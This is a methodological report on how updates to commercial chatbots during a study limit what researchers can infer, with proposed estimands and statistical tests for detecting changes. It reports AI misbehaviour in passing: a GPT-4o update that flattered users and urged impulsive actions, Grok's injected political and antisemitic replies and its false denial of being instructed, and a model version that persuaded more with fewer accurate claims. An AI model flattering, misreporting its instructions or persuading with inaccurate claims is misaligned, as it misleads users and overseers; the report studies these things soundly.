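# Studying deployed AI systems whose models change during the study: limits of inference and proposed remedies

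## What a deployed AI system consists of and how it changes

Researchers in education, medicine, psychology and computer science study commercial AI products such as chatbots, tutoring programs, and agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that run these products keep changing them, sometimes several times a month, including while studies are under way. Results collected over twelve weeks may therefore describe two or three different systems with the same name.

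A chat product is built around a model, a trained neural network that turns text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and one fixed set of weights is called a snapshot. The deployed system includes the model and everything else that produces the reply a user sees. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) list hidden instructions, filters, web search, customisation to the user and concealed reasoning steps among the parts that may surround the model, and they doubt whether "language model" is still the right name for the whole system.

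### From a message to a reply

The product name shown in a chat assistant is usually an alias, a label that the provider can point at different snapshots of a model over time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that by May 2025 the version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's ChatGPT had gone through five major updates without a change of name. Programmers also use aliases when they reach models through an API, a connection that lets one program send text to another. The API name "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" pointed to a revised model from 10 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). Some providers also offer dated names. GPT-4o had three, and a researcher could request one of them for a whole study, a practice known as pinning. People who use the ordinary app rarely have that choice.

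Before the user's message reaches the model, the system adds other text around it. The most important piece is normally the system prompt, instructions that the provider writes and the user does not see. Stored notes about the user (the product's "memory") may come next, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation. Small differences in this surrounding text can change a model's answers considerably. Michaelov and colleagues report that most chat products keep their system prompts secret. They name Anthropic's assistant, Claude, as one of the few whose maker publishes any part of the prompt.

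A router may then choose which model gets the text. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* described the product as "a single auto-switching system", with a fast Instant model and a slower Thinking model that reasons at length before it answers. The choice can also depend on how much someone has used the service. From March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT switched paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The choice can depend on the user's plan too. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, when GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT's chat tab on 7 October 2026, most paid plans got GPT-6 Sol, while the free plan and the cheap Go plan got GPT-6 Luna, starting a day later. Two participants who both report using "GPT-6 in ChatGPT" may therefore have used different models.

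Copies of the chosen model run on many machines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an account of faults in 2025, describes Claude running on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each with its own optimised code. Customers reach Claude through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and a load balancer spreads their requests over the available servers. The server computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the model calls a tool such as a web search or a calculator, the server adds the result to the text, where it influences the tokens that follow. A filter may block or alter the finished reply, and providers seldom document what their filters do.

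Most of these parts can change while the weights stay the same. Which part changed makes little difference to someone studying the replies, so "update" here means any change to the deployed system that alters the distribution of its outputs.

### Kinds of update

The simplest kind of change is a new snapshot released under an old name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with one that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes as "noticeably more sycophantic". It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, so a study running that spring could include a few days when the model behaved markedly differently from before and after. Retiring a model has a similar effect. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations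 continued with a newer model, so a single chat could contain responses from two models.

Instructions are quicker to change than weights. The best-known cases concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that somebody had changed the prompt without permission to call for a specific response on a political topic. Reuters' *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed the normal review process. An xAI co-founder had given much the same explanation in February, when Grok briefly suppressed sources that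 accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

After the May incident xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Late on 7 July, an update to other code in the product restored a set of discarded instructions. For 16 hours, until the company disabled the bot, Grok posted antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's diagnosis. Its engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of the instructions to see what each does, and traced the behaviour to three lines, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending the politically correct and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Only xAI could run those experiments, so the diagnosis depends on the company's own account. Willison found that the line about political correctness was not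 in the history of the prompts xAI had published, so a public prompt is useful evidence about a system but may not be the prompt in use.

Settings and ordinary product software matter as well. In spring 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

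- On 4 March the company lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model went on working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps. The fix came on 10 April.
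- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that capped final replies at 100 words and the text between tool calls at 25. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one of them, and the line went on 20 April.

The API was unaffected throughout, so a researcher querying the same models there would have seen none of the changes that a researcher studying Claude Code encountered. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code immediately. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms broadly match.

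Routing rules change both deliberately and by accident. For some time before October 2025, OpenAI's router sent the parts of conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models. On 3 October, after retraining GPT-5 Instant to handle such cases, the company began sending them to that model instead. An update like this has no visible effect on most conversations but may have a large effect on a few, and those few would make up most of a study of vulnerable users.

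On 5 August 2025, Anthropic accidentally began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts, which made the replies worse. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to the load balancer on 29 August, the share rose, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again with the next one. The problem was therefore concentrated in particular users and conversations, and a study that treated every reply as an independent draw would have misjudged its margin of error. The misrouted share also varied by sales channel, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

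Two further faults overlapped with this one. From 25 August, a misconfiguration on Google's chips occasionally gave high probability to tokens that did not belong, so an English question might get a reply with Thai characters in it. Separately, a change to the code that picks tokens exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, and the bug sometimes excluded the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic admits that its own evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An academic team with a few hundred prompts should probably not expect to notice such faults by chance.

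Users suspect compression more than any other kind of update, but it is also the hardest for them to document. A provider can compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation), which makes it cheaper to run and may make it somewhat worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) both warn that providers might do this quietly, but neither documents a confirmed case. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Secret compression is plausible, but it is a weak default explanation for a week of poor output. Unexplained changes of some kind do seem common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 API endpoints every hour for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes.

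### Why identical requests get different replies

None of this means that a different answer to the same question is a sign of an update. Chat systems usually pick each token at random, in proportion to its probability. The model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and a setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

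Suppose the reply to the claim about the Great Wall can start with only two tokens, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "Actually" with a score of 1. The reply then starts with "Yes" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. An unchanged system can therefore agree with one user and correct another who makes the same claim. The first token also affects the rest of the reply, because the model computes each later token from the text so far.

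Identical requests can get different replies even at a temperature near zero, where the system should always pick the top-scoring token, because the scores themselves vary. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps affects the last digits of a result. For example, in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give very slightly different results. A change in batch size can change that order. Successive requests may also run on different chips. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. The values fluctuated around an average.

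Such variation is usually far too small to affect the choice of token, but it matters when two candidates are almost tied, which is not rare. For their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues searched for inputs that produce more than one first token at the lowest available temperature, and found them easily on most of the commercial endpoints they tried. A single changed reply is therefore very weak evidence that the system has changed. Detecting an update takes repeated requests and a statistical test of whether the frequency of each reply has changed.

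### A twelve-week study

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical study as an example. A research team spends 12 weeks measuring how often a commercial chat assistant agrees with users' false statements. The provider updates the assistant at the start of week 7. The assistant agrees with 20% of the false statements in weeks 1 to 6 and 30% in weeks 7 to 12.

One update in 12 weeks, on a known date, is a generous assumption. Had the team picked ChatGPT and begun on Monday 5 January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* would have given it this calendar:

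| Week | Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 January | Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, at one setting by mistake |
| 3 | 22 January | New personality instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant |
| 5 | 3–4 February | A further cut in thinking time; reversal of the mistake |
| 6 | 10 February | Update to GPT-5.2 Instant |
| 6 | 13 February | Retirement of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and other older models |
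| 9 | 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| 9 | 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| 10 | 11 March | Removal of the GPT-5.1 models |
| 11 | 16 March | Update to GPT-5.3 Instant |
| 11 | 18 March | GPT-5.4 mini as the fallback for heavy users |

These are only the changes that OpenAI chose to list. Even in the simplified version, with its single update, the team faces three problems.

The object of the study has changed. If both halves contain equally many statements, the average over the 12 weeks is 25%, a rate that neither version of the assistant had. The team also cannot assume that the update caused the rise, because the users may have changed too, for example if a school term began or a false rumour spread. Google Flu Trends is an earlier example of changes in a product being confused with changes in the world. From 2008 Google used what people typed into its search engine to estimate how much influenza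 there was, and by early 2013 its estimates were more than double the official US figures for doctor visits. David Lazer and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2014 that Google's own changes to the search engine, such as suggested search terms, were part of the problem, because they changed what people typed whether or not anyone was ill.

Outsiders can query the assistant but cannot inspect its components or obtain the model's weights, whereas anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model. The extra agreement might come from new weights, from an instruction in the system prompt to be warmer, or from a router that now sends more people to a smaller model. Michaelov and colleagues call the difficulty of telling such causes apart the credit assignment problem, and argue that there is currently no reliable way to solve it for closed products. Outside tests can narrow down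 the causes of a measured difference, within limits.

The assistant's words may not show what it values, if it values anything. A value here means a stable tendency that guides choices across many situations towards the same end. Agreement with a false statement might reflect a tendency to please, but it might equally come from ignorance of the fact or an instruction to keep replies short. Asking the assistant does not settle the matter. In the May 2025 incident, CNBC reproduced Grok's "white genocide" replies and then asked the chatbot whether its makers had programmed it to promote the idea. Grok said no, and that its purpose was to give factual, helpful and safe answers. The company later found the instruction in the prompt.

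## Deciding what the study makes a claim about

At the end of the 12 weeks, the team in the example could write that the assistant agrees with false statements 25% of the time. The figure would be correct, but readers could interpret the sentence in at least six ways. The update in week 7 matters a great deal for some of these interpretations and not at all for others, and readers cannot tell from the data alone which one the team means. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, makes a similar point about psychology experiments on language models. A researcher might treat the same response as evidence of what the model can do, of what learning from text alone can produce, or of how people would respond.

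In statistics, a study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. When a study examines a changing product, the definition of the estimand has to include a system and a period as well as a measure.

### Six meanings of "25% of the time"

On the narrowest reading, the sentence is about one snapshot. The estimand is the probability that this snapshot, run with stated settings and instructions, agrees with a statement drawn from a defined list. An update doesn't change this probability, so the old snapshot's rate is still 20% after the provider replaces it. But the update affects which data are relevant. A team that pinned the old snapshot can still measure it in week 12, as long as the provider keeps it available. A team that used the alias has to report data from before and after the update separately. If it doesn't know when the update happened, it can't tell which snapshot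 produced which data and cannot support a claim about either one.

Most readers outside computer science would probably assume that the sentence is about the service, as people encountered it during those 12 weeks. This estimand is an average weighted by use:

$$\theta = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the rate at which version *k* agreed, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of the relevant conversations that it handled. The answer is 25% if use was steady, and 27.5% if three-quarters of the conversations took place after the update. The number of test statements the team sent in each half doesn't indicate these weights, and outsiders seldom know them. If a router or a price plan gives people different models in the same week, the sum has to include those models too. The rates should also come from false statements that users actually made, which may differ from a list that researchers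 wrote. Conversations that users donate are one source of these statements.

A third possible claim is about a line of successive models, for example that this company's assistants tend to accept about a quarter of false statements. Each version then counts as one observation, however many people used it. The update helps by adding an observation, but the team still has only two. If the two versions were random draws from a longer series, the 95% confidence interval for the average of the series would run from zero to almost 90%. Sending more statements to the same two versions would hardly narrow the interval. Successive versions are also not really random draws, since a developer often builds each one from the last.

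A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models from several developers, and this study covers only two versions of one product. The update makes almost no difference here, because the study could not have supported such a claim even if the model had stayed the same. A larger sample can also be hard to interpret. Ong asks what researchers should infer when one model shows an ability that others of similar design lack, and leaves the question open.

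So far the claims have been about replies, but a school or a health service may care more about people, and in particular whether those with access to the assistant end up with more false beliefs than they would have had without it. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the model as an intervention and measuring its effects on people, instead of giving it personality questionnaires as if it were a human subject. The estimand is the difference between outcomes with and without access, which a randomised trial estimates by comparing two groups.

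An update halfway through a 12-week trial changes the treatment. The effect of 12 weeks' access, update included, is still meaningful, but the effect of the new version alone can't be estimated from people who used both, because whatever they picked up in the first six weeks stays with them. Mitchell and colleagues note that most existing trials last a few weeks, and they want longer ones because some harms may appear only after months of use. But a longer trial will usually include more updates, unless the researchers control the model.

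The weakest claim is that a behaviour occurred, for example that the assistant agreed with a certain false statement on a certain date. One well-documented conversation is enough to support this claim, and it stays true after any later update. The claim that a behaviour does not occur is much easier to overturn. Ong points out that a model's success shows something is possible, while a failure proves little, because a newer model may succeed. If the assistant rejected all of 500 independently drawn false statements, a standard rule of thumb would put the upper 95% confidence limit for its true rate of agreement at about 3/500, or 0.6%. That limit would apply only to the version tested and to statements of that kind, so the team would have to start again after an update.

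Under the checklist that Michaelov and colleagues propose, authors make an existence claim only if they say that at least one system behaved in a specific way at one specific time. "The assistant agreed that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" meets this condition, but "the assistant is sycophantic" is a general claim because it attributes a trait to the system.

### What a closed system can support

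Most of these cases share a difficulty that Michaelov and colleagues call the "versioning problem". Past outputs are informative about a model only if the same model is still offered under that name, and users of a closed product cannot count on that. Researchers also cannot assume that a new version will resemble the old one, since even further training on similar text can change a model abruptly. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since retired both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat that part of the study.

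A provider could solve most of this by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time, and giving assurances that outsiders have reason to trust. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all three. Pinning a version only partly meets the first condition, because faults like those in Claude in 2025 can change the replies while the weights stay the same.

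How much this matters depends on the goal of the research. Michaelov and colleagues distinguish evaluation (measuring what a model does), comparison (doing so for two or more models) and interpretability (explaining why a model does it). Their conclusions are as follows:

| Goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a behaviour or ability exists | Yes | Yes |
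| Producing candidate solutions that someone can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Only in principle, if researchers can deal with versioning | Yes |
| Comparison | Only in principle; they must also separate the model from the parts around it | Yes |
| Interpretability from behaviour | Only in principle; they must also make up for information the provider withholds | Yes |
| Interpretability from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; it may also take training data or code |

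The row on evaluation is more lenient than the text of the paper, which counts the difficulty of separating the model from its surroundings as a threat to evaluation too. The two are consistent if we distinguish evaluating the model from evaluating the whole product. Researchers need to strip away system prompts, filters and tools only if they want to measure the model alone. Michaelov and colleagues accept that measuring the whole product would be possible if versions were stable.

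They conclude that closed models in their present form are "generally unsuitable" for evaluation, comparison and interpretability. They make exceptions for the goals in the first two rows. A closed system can show that some level of performance is achievable, and it can propose a mathematical proof, whose validity doesn't depend on what produced it. They also make an exception for research on how AI affects individuals and society. They write that such research should generally look at the systems people currently use, and that authors should explicitly justify the choice.

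This last exception covers much of the work on chatbots in education, medicine and psychology, which studies what happens to the people who use them. Running Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, on a university server would keep the model the same for the whole study, but it would not show whether ChatGPT misleads its users.

The argument for the general conclusion also has a gap. Michaelov and colleagues limit their analysis to research that generalises at least somewhat to a model's future behaviour, but an average over a past period need not do that. An opinion poll from March describes opinion in March, and it remains suitable for research even if voters later change their minds. A dated estimate of how often a service agreed with its users is also suitable, provided the researchers sampled real use reasonably well.

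The popularity of a closed system is a good reason to study that product, but it does not make the product stable. A teacher who reads the result a year later will want to know about the assistant pupils are using then, and needs further reason to think the old figure still applies. Popularity is also not a reason to choose ChatGPT for a study of language models in general. On balance, "generally unsuitable" seems right for claims about a model reached through an alias and for most claims about why models behave as they do, but it is too strong for claims about a service over a stated period or about the effects of access to it.

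Michaelov and colleagues also consider the objection that only closed models have the most advanced abilities. They reply that reported performance is a poor reason to prefer a closed model, because the reports need reliable evidence. This reply is fair for benchmark scores, but less convincing when a closed system has solved a hard problem and others have checked the solution. By Michaelov and colleagues' own reasoning, such a solution is a sound existence proof, and it may be reason enough to study the system that produced it.

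### When two versions are the same intervention

Trials of AI tutors show how hard it can be to say what stays the same across an update. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, the exams that most pupils in England take at about 16. For four weeks, the treatment group spent about half an hour a week on a Medly activity, while the control group spent the same time revising with any other resources they liked. The Medly group then scored 0.33 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). Medly's maker paid for the evaluation, and only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the last one; dropout was heavier in the control group. Harrison and colleagues call the result provisional.

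They describe an AI tutor as a "moving intervention" and separate three aspects of it:

- The technological implementation includes the interface and the underlying models, and it may change quickly.
- The instructional features, such as adaptive practice, feedback on errors and step-by-step support, may be more stable.
- The pedagogical intention is the broad aim, for instance that pupils recall what they know, find their mistakes and improve their answers. It may last longest of all.

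On this view, a software update does not automatically create a new intervention, and evidence from one version can carry over to the next as long as the features and the intention remain.

The distinction is useful for describing what changed, but researchers cannot use it to decide whether two versions are the same. If the week 7 update had been made to a tutor, and the tutor then accepted more of its pupils' wrong answers, the developer's intention would be unchanged and "feedback on errors" would still be on the list of features, yet pupils might learn less. Researchers would have to record both whether a feature is present and what it does, such as the share of wrong answers that the tutor corrects.

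Causal inference offers a stricter test. Donald Rubin's "stable unit treatment value assumption", which underlies most analyses of trials, requires among other things that a treatment have no hidden versions that would lead to different outcomes for the same person. In practice, a team could relax this slightly and count two versions as the same intervention if swapping them would change the average outcome by less than a margin chosen in advance. Whether two versions count as the same then depends on which outcome is measured. An update that shortens replies might not affect test scores but might change how long pupils keep working. Applying the test properly also requires data on both versions. Until a team has those data, it can only assume that the versions are the same, though measurements of the features can make that assumption more or less plausible.

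Besides the software, how teachers use it and what the control group uses can also vary. In the Medly study, teachers from six of the 39 teacher-run trials returned a survey about how they had used the tutor. Two had set it as homework and four had used it in lessons. Some control pupils had used other digital platforms, which may also be updated, so the comparison can change even when the tutor does not.

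Harrison and colleagues propose repeating small randomised trials as the product develops, to estimate the distribution of its effects across versions, schools and pupils. That distribution is the estimand for a line of models, applied to people, and estimating it requires many trials with good records of the version used in each. Their own paper describes Medly as several layers of large language models linked to a knowledge base, but does not name the models or give a version number.

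### How far two versions of GPT-4o differed

The best available test of whether versions with the same name, purpose and instructions have nearly the same effect on people comes from research on political persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large experiments in which UK adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation. The third experiment included two versions of GPT-4o, dated 6 August 2024 and 27 March 2025, and drew their persuasion strategies at random from the same set of eight.

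| Model | Experiment | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 8.43 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | March to April 2025 | 8.45 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | April to May 2025 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | April to May 2025 | 11.76 |
| Grok-3 | April to May 2025 | 9.05 |

The newer version moved opinion about a third further than the older one. The gap was 3.50 points (95% confidence interval 2.91 to 4.09) in a direct comparison that also included conversations in which a second model had picked the most persuasive replies. The share of factual claims that a fact-checking model rated accurate was 12.53 points lower for the newer version. The older version, from August, was much closer in persuasiveness to Grok-3, another company's model, than to its own successor.

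The three results for the August version make it unlikely that the gap is due to sampling error. They come from separate experiments over about five months and differ by less than 0.2 points, even though the later two experiments covered a far wider range of political issues. A dated snapshot gave consistent results here, while the name "GPT-4o" covered two versions that differed considerably in how persuasive they were.

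Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training, the stage in which a developer adapts a model after it has learned from a large body of text. They treat the two versions as equal in size, but OpenAI has not published the size of either, so the evidence for the difference is stronger than the evidence for its cause. The newer version's identity is also somewhat uncertain. None of the three dated GPT-4o names that Michaelov and colleagues list is from March 2025, and OpenAI released and withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o in ChatGPT while the third experiment was running. If Hackenburg and colleagues reached the newer version through an alias, some participants may have talked to a different model.

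The same experiments show why supporting a claim about language models in general can require control over their training. Across 17 models, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasion. The gain was 1.83 points among the open-weight models that the researchers had adapted for chat in a uniform way, but only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, among models that their developers had adapted using different, undisclosed methods. The general pattern was clear only among the models the researchers had adapted themselves, which they could not have done without the weights.

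### Choosing an estimand before collecting data

In the example, 20%, 25%, 27.5% and 30% could each be the correct answer to some question about the assistant, so a team that has seen the results may be tempted to choose an estimand to suit the results. The team can avoid this by taking a few steps before week 1, ideally recorded in a public, dated plan.

1. Write the sentence that will report the main result and identify its subject: a snapshot, a service over a period, a line of models, language models in general, people with access, or a single event.
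2. Add the details that would let a stranger calculate the number. These are the product and price plan, the settings, the dates, the source of the statements or participants, the scoring rule, and the weights or comparison group. The team might settle on "the share of false statements about health, from conversations donated by users of the free app between 5 January and 29 March, that the assistant accepted, with each statement counted once".
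3. Imagine an update halfway through, and write down what it would do to that number. If it would change the weights, plan to measure use in each period. If it would destroy the claim, pin a snapshot, switch to an open-weight model or make a more modest claim.
4. For an effect on people, decide which features of the system to measure throughout, and how large a difference in outcomes would make the new version a different intervention.
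5. Choose a fallback. If an update arrives and nobody can date it, the team could still report that the assistant accepted particular false statements on particular days. It could also report an average for the whole period, if its sample followed real use, but it could not give a rate for either version.

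## Checking whether the system has changed

A team can separate the data from before and after an update only if it knows that the update happened and roughly when. The provider's records are the easiest source to check, and the team should read them every week. These records leave out many changes, though, so the team also has to test the system itself. Teams usually do this by sending a fixed set of reference prompts, which are inputs used only for this purpose, at regular intervals and comparing the replies statistically.

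### Names, notices and fingerprints

A dated model name protects a study against one kind of update, the replacement of one snapshot by another, but an undated name doesn't. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July, the name "gpt-5.6" pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the family's three models, according to an entry in the company's *Changelog*. A researcher who had recorded only "gpt-5.6" would need that entry to know which model had replied.

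Retirement schedules show when an API name will stop working. OpenAI gives the date in a field called "shutdown_date", which a program can check every day. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gave notice on 8 May 2026 for "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest", and OpenAI's API reference lists 10 August as their last day. That is 94 days' notice, 10 days longer than a 12-week study. An email to developers, which a user posted on OpenAI's forum as *Deprecation notice*, gave three to six months' notice for a batch of older models, including several dated snapshots.

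Pinning a snapshot works only while that snapshot is available. Four dated GPT-5 snapshots are due to shut down on 10 December 2026, in week 10 of a study that began on 5 October. In the forum post *Clarification needed*, a customer who had pinned the GPT-5 mini snapshot could not tell from the notice whether the undated model name would keep working.

Release notes and schedules cover only what the provider knows about and has decided to announce. They omit a fault like the August 2025 misrouting of Claude requests until someone at the company finds it. Response metadata is another source, and it comes with each reply. OpenAI's API can return a short code, the "system fingerprint", that stands for the configuration behind the reply. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two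 months. It defines a name as stable, for a given period and group of users, if it leads to the same configuration every time. None of the six names met this standard, including the dated snapshots.

A new code may mean only that the provider has changed its servers, with no measurable effect on the replies. An unchanged code is weak evidence that the system is the same, because outsiders can't check what the code covers. Although the codes can't show that the replies have changed, they are free and worth storing with every reply because they can help date a change that the team has found in some other way.

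It is also easy to ask the system which model it is, but the answers are nearly useless. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put each such question 500 times to several open-weight models and to compressed versions of them. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time. Telling a model in its system prompt that it was Llama often changed the name it gave.

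### Comparing two batches of replies

Suppose the team sends its reference prompts just before week 1 and again in week 8. Since even an unchanged system varies its replies, the team needs to know whether both batches could plausibly have come from one probability distribution, which makes this a two-sample test. Write *P*(*y*|*x*) for the probability of reply *y* to prompt *x* at the earlier time and *Q*(*y*|*x*) for the probability at the later time. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

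$$H_0:\; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \text{ for every reference prompt } x$$

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change that did take place.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form for commercial language models, and most later work starts from theirs. Their basic experiment uses 25 prompts, each a scrap of Wikipedia text that the model has to continue, with about ten replies of up to 50 tokens per prompt in each batch. To compare two replies to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the batches is then

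$$D = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where the first two terms are the average number of matches between two replies from the same batch, and the last average is for replies from different batches. If replies match in 12 positions on average within each batch but in only 9 across batches, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

A permutation test checks whether a distance of 6 is larger than chance would be likely to produce. The team pools the replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two new batches of the original sizes, and computes the distance again, repeating this many times. If the system has not changed, the real "before" and "after" split is equivalent to another random split, so its distance should not be unusually large. If 8 of 1,000 random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.008.

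In simulations with five open-weight models, this test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions. It also detected fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This suggests that reference prompts need not resemble the study's own material to reveal a change in the weights. But Cai and colleagues found that the same test's power against compression stayed below 20% on the smaller models they tried.

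Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. All 31 offered versions of Llama, so the "before" batch could come from the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints failed the test. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The measure of similarity determines what kind of change the test can find. If a team scores each reply only as agreeing or disagreeing with a false statement, its test can detect only changes in the rate of agreement. Counting matching tokens can detect many more kinds of change, but it can make a trivial difference look serious. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a token-matching test on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, and it reported a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which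 shifted all the later characters by one. Once they put the space back, the test reported a difference in 21% of trials.

### Log-probabilities

A reply in text shows only which tokens the system happened to pick. Some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the likeliest candidates, which carry far more information per request. The tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues needs just one token of output. The team sends the letter "x", asks for a single token, and stores the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. It does this perhaps ten times now and ten times later. For each candidate *i* it averages the log-probability within each batch, and the test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages:

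$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appear in either batch. A token missing from one reply's list gets the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the average for "Hello" moves from −0.50 to −0.62 while the average for "X" moves from −1.40 to −1.22. Then *S* is (0.12 + 0.18)/2 = 0.15. Whether 0.15 is large depends on how much the values fluctuate between identical requests, which a permutation test accounts for, as before.

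To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. They trained some for between 1 and 512 further steps, added random noise to the weights of others, and deleted a share of the weights in the rest. They report the results as an AUC, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false alarms as the threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered version gives a higher test statistic than comparing the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

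| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The intervals for log-probabilities and the benchmark overlap, so it is uncertain whether log-probabilities are more accurate, but they are far cheaper. The AUC averages over changes that range from barely perceptible to severe, so 0.915 is not the probability of detecting the next real update.

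The methods differ more clearly in the smallest change they can detect. Equality testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half the weights had been deleted. The benchmark reached it at about a sixteenth, and log-probability tracking at about one in a thousand. All three had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little. The test models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and commercial models may behave differently.

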